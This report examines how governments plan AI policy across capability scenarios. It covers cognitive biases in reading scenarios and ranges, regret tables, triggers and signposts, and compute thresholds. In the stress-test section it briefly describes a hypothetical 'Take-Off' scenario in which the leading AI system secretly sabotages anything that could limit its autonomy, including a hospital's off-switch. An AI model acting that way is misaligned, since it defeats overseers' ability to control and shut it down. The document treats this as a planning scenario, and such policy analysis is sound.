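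The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a formal account of such effects in 1994, called support theory. In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves:

judged probability of *A* = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*))

where *s*(*A*) is how strongly the evidence seems to support description *A*, and *s*(*B*) is the same for the alternative. Listing the ways an outcome could come about tends to raise its support. Suppose an official gives "AI progress stalls by 2030" a support of 2 and its alternative 8, which makes a stall 20% likely in her judgement. If the description becomes "investors pull out, good data run short or a war cuts off the supply of chips", the support might rise to 4 and the judged probability to 33%, though she has learned nothing new about AI.

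If an assessor asked experts about the OECD's four scenarios one at a time, each with its full pathway, their probabilities could add up to well over 100%. Asking them to divide 100% among the four would prevent that, but they could still give too much to the scenario with the most persuasive pathway.

### Which scenario do readers follow?

Many people believe that readers given a set of scenarios settle on the middle one. Goodwin and colleagues raised this possibility and left out a middle scenario to draw attention to the extremes. Their experiment therefore can't test this belief, but it did reveal a different habit.

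The students gave too much weight to the latest week's demand. For each unit that demand was above average, students without scenarios raised their forecasts by about 1.1 units, and students with scenarios raised theirs by about 1.5. Goodwin and colleagues infer that students with scenarios focused on the one that matched the latest figure and discounted the other. If officials read AI scenarios the same way, they will focus on the acceleration scenario after a record result and on the stall scenario after a disappointing release.

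The analogy is imperfect, because the latest movement in the students' charts was pure noise, while a new AI result contains some information. An official who moved towards the faster scenarios after seeing Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon in February 2026 would have been right, judging by METR's results in November.

The belief that people choose the scenario that suits them has better support, at least where they have a personal stake. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000), participants described pessimistic ways in which a task of their own might go, but disregarded them when predicting when they would finish. An official estimating when her department's new casework system will be ready is in much the same position, whereas one reading about the worldwide pace of AI research has less reason to favour a particular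 answer, unless her budget depends on it.

Experts' judgements may also shift towards investments that suit the scenario they are given. Within each type of organisation, Phadnis and colleagues randomly assigned each expert to one scenario for the morning. At the port, 47% of changed judgements became more favourable to the investment. The figure was 63% for investments that the group had found useful in its scenario and 31% for those it had found wasteful. Colleagues' arguments may have caused some of this shift, because the same people discussed the scenario and voted on what was useful in it. Either way, a team that works only on the UK's Take-Off scenario will probably come to favour whatever would help in a take-off more than it did before.

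Experts who had been certain beforehand changed about 36% of their judgements after reading one scenario, while those with any lower level of confidence changed about three-quarters. Part of that gap comes from the scale itself, because someone who already supports a project with complete certainty cannot become more favourable to it.

*Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports an experiment in which readers of a best-case or worst-case scenario made more extreme forecasts, and were more confident in them, when they had also seen the opposite scenario. Someone who reads Slow Burn just before Take-Off may therefore expect larger job losses from Take-Off than if they had read it alone. A department that wants estimates of job losses in each scenario could avoid this by giving each one to a separate group, as Phadnis and colleagues did in the morning, and then comparing the results.

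### Effects on choices

Scenarios may change what people choose more than they improve what people predict. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017), participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery, using a decision tool based on either scenarios or forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario users more often chose strategies that performed well across the full range of uncertainties. This seems to be largely because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

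The experts in Phadnis and colleagues' third workshop, at a US federal transport agency, shifted in a similar direction. For each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, they chose among four options, ranging from committing to specific projects to allocating money without naming any. The share of answers favouring specific projects, the least flexible option, fell from 65% to 50% after the experts saw several scenarios. These percentages come from 351 pairs of answers but only 27 people, so they are less precise than they would be if each pair came from a different person.

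A robust or flexible choice usually means giving something up, so it is not automatically better. A reader who concentrates on the worst case may give up too much to avoid an unlikely loss. The fishery result is a good reason to use scenarios when a ministry has been ignoring serious dangers, but a weaker one when it already spends heavily on addressing them.

### How people read a range

If a report gives only the two ends of a range, readers have to guess which values are likelier. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment in which people chose among shapes for the distribution behind a range. About as many people thought every value was equally likely as thought the central values were likelier. People who were better with numbers tended to favour the central values, and a few participants thought the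 extremes were likelier.

Some readers favour the top of a range. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a study in which Americans read that a chemical in drinking water would most likely cause cancer in 1 person in a million, but that the true risk could be anywhere from zero to 10 in a million. About half of them thought the highest figure was correct, despite the best estimate in the text.

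Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing What You Want to See*, found in two studies that readers' motives and worldviews also affected which values in a range they thought likely. According to the review, people who accepted climate change were more likely to see the central or higher values in a range for future warming as the probable ones. People who were less accepting more often treated all values as equally likely or favoured the lower ones. Skill with numbers did not explain this difference, which shrank when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear.

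Bengio and colleagues project that efficiency will improve two- to sixfold a year. A sceptic can read this range as roughly twofold, and an enthusiast as roughly sixfold. Printing the threefold annual gain that Bengio and colleagues estimate for past years beside the range would make both readings harder to justify.

Readers may not notice how wide a range is. In an experiment reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), people read a UK unemployment figure with its published range, a range half as wide, or one twice as wide. The width made no significant difference to how uncertain they thought the figure was. They had nothing to compare it with, and most readers of an AI assessment are in the same position when they see a range for a time horizon. Converting the range's width into months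 of progress would help them judge it.

### Ranges, vague caveats and trust

Officials sometimes avoid ranges because they fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce public trust. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this by giving some people a plain number, some the same number with a range, and others the number with a sentence saying it was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the comparison with Covid-19 figures, first in 12 countries and then in the UK. The table gives average trust in the number, out of seven.

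| Study | Participants | Number alone | With a range | With a vague caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Bles and colleagues, first experiment | 1,122 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | 10,519 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Kerr and colleagues, UK | 2,309 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

The range had little effect in any of the three, and the vague caveat always had a larger negative effect. A range barely changed trust in the people behind the number, and a caveat lowered it only slightly, if at all. Van der Bles and colleagues also tested ranges on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to a rate of 3.9% made the rate seem a little less certain but had no detectable effect on trust.

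Most of these figures described the present, and people might react differently to uncertainty about the future. Kerr and colleagues' UK study is the most relevant here because half of its participants read a forecast, which put daily deaths for the coming week at 591. Some of them also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. The range harmed trust in the forecast no more than it harmed trust in the current figure. However, Kerr and colleagues cite another study in which people who saw future Covid deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists than those who saw a single number.

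In the UK study, people who saw a range did not rate the number as any more uncertain than people who saw the number alone did. Some of them may have trusted it just as much because they did not take in the range. A small fall in trust in a number can be the right response to learning that it is uncertain, as van der Bles and colleagues acknowledge. An assessor has more reason to worry about losing trust in the institution, and these experiments suggest that a range is unlikely to cause that.

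The ranges in AI assessments are also far wider than those in these experiments. The top of the range for Covid deaths was only about three times the bottom. None of the experiments shows how people would react to a range as wide as the OECD's for 2030, and some might reasonably conclude from it that the forecasters don't know what will happen.

### How readers interpret "likely" and "unlikely"

Official assessments often describe the chance of an outcome in words, which readers interpret very differently. The UN climate panel uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a study in which the typical reader took "very likely" to mean about 65% to 75%, and answers varied with readers' beliefs about climate change. Printing the number beside the words brought readers' interpretations closer to the intended meaning.

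If readers discount the "likely not" in Bengio and colleagues' judgement about energy limits as heavily as they discounted "very likely", some will plan for a shortage that the writers think is unlikely. GO-Science's key findings also use "likely", so readers could misread them in the same way.

"Unlikely" can cause the opposite problem, leading readers to treat a small chance as no chance. The review describes an experiment in which people saw a chart of laptop battery lives that ranged from 2.5 to 4.5 hours. When asked for an "improbable" battery life, they tended to name five or six hours, which no battery had reached, rather than a value that had occurred in 10% of cases. An official who reads that a stall in AI progress is "unlikely" may similarly conclude that it won't happen. Adding a number might not prevent this. The review cites later research on future events in which the effect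 persisted even when the text included one.

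## Planning policy across several capability paths

A ministry can plan for AI without first settling how likely AI progress is to stall. It can check how a policy would perform in each scenario, look for conditions that would make the policy fail, and decide in advance which events would lead it to revise the policy.

### Backcasting, stress tests and shocks

GO-Science recommends three exercises to departments. In the first, backcasting, officials describe the future their department wants in 2030, work backwards to find the steps that lead to it, and separate the steps the UK controls from those it can only influence. Suppose a health department wants every hospital in 2030 to be able to switch off a faulty AI system and keep treating patients. Hospitals would have to rehearse this in 2029, so suppliers would have to build in the switch by 2028, and the department would have to write it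 into contracts in 2027. The timetable is the weak point, because the rehearsals would come too late if hospitals already depended on AI by 2028.

In a stress test, officials place a plan in each scenario and ask what would help or hinder it, who would gain or lose, and what they would have to start, stop or change today to keep it working. The hospital plan would have problems even in Augmented Growth, where the economy booms, because many workers depend entirely on AI and struggle when it fails. In Transformation Economy, large organisations run with very few staff, so there may be nobody to take over. In Take-Off, the leading AI system secretly sabotages anything that could limit its autonomy, and the switch itself may not work. Keeping enough trained staff and making them practise without AI would help in the first two scenarios, but much less in Take-Off, where the system also controls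 critical infrastructure outside the hospital.

A shock test disrupts the plan partway through. GO-Science distinguishes three kinds of shock, which are policies that unexpectedly fail, trends that stop, and events that nobody expected. In one of its examples, a safety check agreed between government and AI companies fails because nobody can test a general system in every use. Welcome developments, such as worldwide support for common safety standards, can also be shocks. The test suits futures that change direction, including the late plateau that the OECD left out of its scenarios. For example, a department could test its plan against progress that continues until 2028 and then stops.

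### Searching for the conditions that break a plan

Five written scenarios may miss the combination of events that would make a plan fail. Robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the research institute RAND, uses a computer to search for that combination. According to RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, the central question is what distinguishes the futures in which a plan succeeds from those in which it fails.

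The method grew out of an argument at RAND in 1982. While a British task force sailed for the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged RAND's combat modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined because, they said, simulations give insight, not predictions. Lempert later argued that the sceptics should instead have asked whether the models could help the British decide which forces to send.

Analysts first agree with decision-makers on the goals, the possible policies, the uncertain quantities and a model that connects them. They test each policy in hundreds or thousands of simulated futures and use statistics to find what the futures where it fails have in common. Then they revise the policy and test it again.

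In 2000 Robalino and Lempert used this approach to compare four climate policies: a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology, both together, and neither. Their economic model had 30 uncertain inputs. They generated 1,611 futures that all reproduced the history of 1950 to 2000 but differed up to tenfold in emissions by the middle of this century. The tax alone did best if climate damage was small and new technology spread easily. In most other futures the combination did best, and where the tax beat it, the margin was small. A computer search for futures that would contradict this result found none.

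*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends the same approach for AI policy. Robalino and Lempert could check their model against fifty years of data on growth and energy use. The approach is harder to apply to AI because nobody has a comparable model of how AI capability leads to unemployment or cybercrime.

Some narrower questions need only simple arithmetic. Suppose a ministry will start work on a cybersecurity law once AI systems can complete 40-hour tasks, and wants the law in force before they can complete tasks of a working month, or 167 hours. If *L* is the time from trigger to law and *T* the doubling time, both in months, the plan succeeds when

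40 × 2^(*L*/*T*) < 167, or *L* < 2.06 × *T*.

If task length doubles every seven months, the ministry has about 14 months. If it doubles every 3.6 months, as it has recently, the ministry has about seven. Officials can use these figures without knowing how likely each rate is, by checking whether they could pass a law in seven months.

### A regret table for three policies

The costs in this example are invented. A ministry can wait, build capacity now (for instance, by hiring specialists and strengthening its defences) or regulate strictly now. The table shows the total cost of each policy by 2030, in millions of pounds, including harm from AI and lost benefits. The number in brackets is the regret, which is the policy's cost minus the lowest cost in the same scenario.

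| Policy | Progress stalls | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 40 (0) | 200 (80) | 900 (600) | 600 |
| Build capacity now | 60 (60) | 70 (30) | 120 (0) | 400 (100) | 100 |
| Regulate strictly now | 200 (200) | 210 (170) | 250 (130) | 300 (0) | 200 |

Under the minimax-regret rule, planners choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is building capacity, which is never more than £100 million worse than the best choice. Under a more cautious rule, they compare only the highest possible cost of each policy and choose strict regulation, because £300 million is less than £400 million or £900 million. Neither rule requires probabilities. The results differ because the second rule leaves out the money strict regulation would waste if AI progress stalled.

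The result also depends on the costs. If building capacity cost £100 million more in every scenario, that option's largest regret would rise to £200 million, tying it with strict regulation. A ministry should therefore check its cost estimates for building capacity before it argues about the OECD's scenarios.

Adding one extreme scenario can also change which policy the rule picks. The OECD counts superintelligence among its plausible variants. Suppose superintelligence would cost £5 billion after waiting, £4 billion after building capacity and £2 billion after strict regulation. Building capacity would then have a largest regret of £2 billion, and the rule would pick strict regulation. Whoever decides which scenarios are plausible enough to include would in effect have chosen the policy.

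Assigning probabilities reduces that dependence, because an extreme scenario then counts only in proportion to its likelihood. The German appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* gives a plateau a 5% probability and continued progress 50%. If the remaining 45% all goes to acceleration, the expected costs are £505 million for waiting, £243 million for building capacity and £270 million for strict regulation. Building capacity is still the cheapest, but by only £27 million. Strict regulation becomes the cheapest if the probability of acceleration passes about 57%, or if superintelligence is given more than about 1.3% and the other probabilities are reduced in proportion.

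Waiting is much harder to defend with these costs. Even a ministry that ruled out continued progress, and thought a stall and a slowdown equally likely, would have to put the chance of acceleration below about 8% to justify waiting. If it gave continued progress a 30% chance, that limit would fall to 1.4%.

### Plans that change when events do

The ministry can build capacity now and draft a strict law to introduce later if AI progress accelerates, rather than choose one policy for the whole period. This plan needs signposts, which are the indicators the ministry watches, and triggers, which are the values of those indicators at which it acts.

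Planners can find signposts by listing the assumptions on which a plan rests. RAND developed this approach to help the US Army revise its plans after the Cold War. A planner picks out the assumptions that would make the plan fail if they proved wrong, then narrows these to the ones that could fail during the plan's lifetime. For each, she looks for a way to make failure less likely, a fallback, and an early warning sign. If a health service assumes that it will always be able to buy leading American AI systems, it could negotiate guaranteed access, keep a downloadable model running as a fallback, and watch for new export restrictions.

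Robalino and Lempert built triggers into both of their climate policies. The carbon tax would rise every year but drop back to its starting level in a recession. The subsidy would end permanently once the technology reached a set share of the market, or if it failed to reach a lower share after a set number of years. The second rule is more unusual because governments often say when they will expand a programme but rarely say what would make them give it up.

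In the invented example, suppose keeping the law ready costs £10 million and a timely trigger saves £80 million if progress accelerates. The largest regret then falls from £100 million to £70 million. But if the trigger comes too late to save anything, the largest regret is £110 million, which is worse than building capacity alone. If a false alarm brought in strict rules while progress was continuing rather than accelerating, at an extra cost of £130 million, the regret would be £140 million.

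Using the 5%, 50% and 45% weights again, and assuming no false alarms, the ready-made law is worth having if the trigger would work in time in at least 28% of accelerations. If continued progress sets off a false alarm 20% of the time, the trigger has to work in time in 64% of accelerations. At a 40% false-alarm rate, the law would bring no net benefit even if the trigger always worked. A ministry therefore needs a signpost that not only responds quickly to good results but also distinguishes acceleration from continued progress.

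### Telling "continues" from "accelerates"

The time horizon is a poor signpost for telling whether progress is continuing or accelerating. Suppose it stood at 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months if progress continues. If progress accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, as Hobbs and colleagues assume. The two paths differ by a factor of two only after 15 months, in early 2028, when the horizon has reached about 780 hours with continued progress and almost 1,600 with accelerating progress. That difference is within the margin of error METR reported for Claude Opus 4.6, and to tell the two values apart at all, METR would need tasks that take people several months.

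Ministries can get earlier warning of an acceleration by monitoring what would cause it. In the OECD's fastest scenario, AI systems learn on the job after release, while in the second fastest they still have trouble doing so. Outsiders can test released models for this ability, for example by giving a system the same office job for a month and checking whether it still makes the first week's mistakes in the fourth. This is probably the best indicator that does not require a company's cooperation, though either a breakthrough in learning or a general acceleration could come without the other.

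AI's contribution to AI research is a more direct signpost, because it is the most likely way for AI progress to speed up further progress. It is also much harder to observe, because it cannot be inferred from released models alone. METR had to work inside Anthropic to estimate the acceleration there, and the company kept most of the key evidence out of the published report.

Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. Details of how one developer sped up its research could help rivals do the same, causing the acceleration that governments want to detect. Officials could avoid most of this problem by asking for a few summary figures, such as how much computing power goes to research and how fast internal test scores are rising, and having an outside evaluator confirm them in confidence. Officials would then learn whether research had sped up, but not how. Every leading developer would have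 to report, since officials could infer little about the others from an acceleration at one company.

Publication delay matters as much as access. METR published its review of Anthropic's July models almost four months later. If the cybersecurity law must follow within seven months of a 40-hour result, a four-month delay uses up more than half of that time. To leave a full year, the ministry would have had to set the trigger at about 17 hours, which AI passed during 2026. To leave the two years that a new law may take from first draft, the trigger would have had to be about an hour and a half, which AI passed in 2025. Drafting the law beforehand gains more time than any improvement in measurement could.

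### Thresholds in law and company policy

Some rules already depend on events rather than dates. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and places extra duties on its developer, once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can calculate this figure before training ends, so the trigger is early and hard to dispute.

The weakness of the Act's threshold is that it measures compute, an input to training, rather than capability. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, as Bengio and colleagues estimate for the recent past, a developer needs only a twenty-seventh as much compute after three years to get the same performance. A model as capable as those the Act first covered could then fall far below the threshold. The Act partly deals with this by letting the European Commission change the threshold and designate models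 below it.

Company safety policies usually tie safeguards to what a model can do. Capability is closer to what governments care about, but it leaves more room for disagreement. In its review, METR could say only that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. Experts still can't confirm that trigger after four months, which makes it of little use for starting measures on time.

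In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend thresholds above which developers would need permission to build a system. Scientists would estimate the benefits and risks, and a political process, ideally involving citizens, would decide how much risk is acceptable. Politicians can set that limit years ahead, before anyone knows which company it will affect. Waiting until a particular model is ready for release gives its developer a reason to lobby for a higher limit.

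### What governments have published about their use of scenarios

There is little published evidence that these methods have changed a government's AI policy. GO-Science writes that departments have used its first set of scenarios "across government to stress test policies" and that the set is in regular demand, but it does not name any of the policies. Thirteen government bodies, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence, took part in workshops to help write the 2026 set, but this does not show that they tested policies against it.

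The Department of Health and Social Care offers the most detailed British case. Its team extended three of the scenarios further into the future and examined how each would affect patients, staff, fairness, and the health and care systems. The team then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others, and analysed the transcripts. The stated aims included testing current strategies and finding actions that would work across several futures. The published account says that the interviews improved the scenarios, but it does not say which strategies the team tested, whether any failed, or what the department changed.

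In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop with the Centre for International Governance Innovation in March 2025. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from industry. They considered five scenarios for 2030, ranging from a stall in AI progress to a superintelligence that nobody can control. Cass-Beggs and da Mota pair each scenario with possible responses. For example, governments would promote AI adoption and strengthen cyber defences in a stall, and would cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of war if two controllable superintelligences were competing.

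Matching responses to scenarios is a useful first step, but a stress test would assess the same response in all five. Stronger cyber defences would probably be worth having in most of them, but promoting adoption could be a mistake in some. The workshop's recommendations are not government policy, and the published report does not describe any policy that changed as a result.

A second Canadian set of scenarios would help little with uncertainty about capability. Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026) describes four futures in which AI is already widespread and its effects on privacy, relationships, accountability and work. One of its imagined documents is a letter from 2035 telling a driver about a settlement with an insurer whose faulty AI set premiums unfairly. Consumer protection officials could use such a story to look for gaps in the law. Policy Horizons, the government's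 foresight unit, wrote the scenarios to inform decisions but says they give no specific policy guidance.

The American examples come mostly from outside government. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) reports that policymakers and others met in the US Capitol in September 2025 to discuss warning signs and "no-regrets" actions. A literal no-regrets action would have zero regret in every column of the table, and none of the three policies there qualifies. Most actions called "no-regrets" have some regret in at least one future, so officials should ask how much.

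RAND has run crisis exercises with a simulated National Security Council. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe scenarios that are both acute crises and signposts on the way to a world transformed by AI. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on four runs of another scenario, a "robot insurgency". Repeating an exercise with different people is good practice because it shows which recommendations depend on the participants. But a signpost that is already a crisis leaves little time to prepare, and the exercises do not show what an actual administration would do.

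In Europe, the Centre for Future Generations says policymakers can use its scenarios for stress tests, but this statement is not evidence that any have done so.

Water planning has a better record. Four cities in North Carolina, including Raleigh and Durham, worked with researchers to coordinate their plans. They replaced fixed operating rules with triggers based on the current risk of running short of water, and linked these triggers to long-term investment decisions. AI ministries have no equivalent of the daily reservoir measurements and decades of rainfall records available to water engineers. Still, a health department could publish the same basic facts: the plan it tested, the conditions in which the plan failed, and what the department changed.

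### Weak protection, delay and missed triggers

A plan that does reasonably well in every scenario may still protect people poorly in the worst one. In the regret table, building capacity costs £100 million more than strict regulation if progress accelerates. If that difference were measured in lives, few ministers would accept it in return for savings if progress stalls. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should put avoiding disaster first, whatever course AI takes, and keep as many long-term options open as it can.

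A ministry can follow that advice by setting a limit on acceptable harm, rejecting every policy that exceeds it in any scenario, and using regret to choose among the rest. This works well if people broadly agree on the worst scenario. If the scenarios include every disaster that nobody can rule out, either no policy passes or only the most restrictive one does, and the choice again depends on who drew up the list. Assigning even a rough probability to the worst scenario would at least make disagreement about it visible.

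A minister who would rather do nothing can also use scenarios as an excuse for delay, by pointing to four plausible futures and asking for more evidence. The regret table partly addresses this because it includes waiting as a policy with its own consequences, and in the example waiting has by far the largest regret. Waiting can still be right if better evidence will arrive soon and the harm can be reversed, but the minister should then name the evidence and set a date for deciding, whether or not the evidence has arrived.

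Triggers are the hardest part to defend, because officials may ignore them. In the bad ending of the Centre for Future Generations' "Plateau" scenario, few people act on a developer's urgent warnings about its downloadable model. Governments wait until 2028, after the hacking has begun, to ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By mid-2026, the largest models in the story had already used more than ten times that many, and nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. This fictional order of events is believable, since governments often legislate after an accident.

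A government can make a trigger harder to ignore by having an independent body take the measurement and by making action the default, so that a minister would have to stop it publicly. But a later parliament can repeal the rule, and Robalino and Lempert did not examine how a legislature could bind its successors. Triggers therefore suit measures that still work if they start a few months late, such as retraining or extra spending on cyber defence. For irreversible steps, such as releasing a dangerous model for anyone to download, requiring permission beforehand is better than waiting for a trigger.
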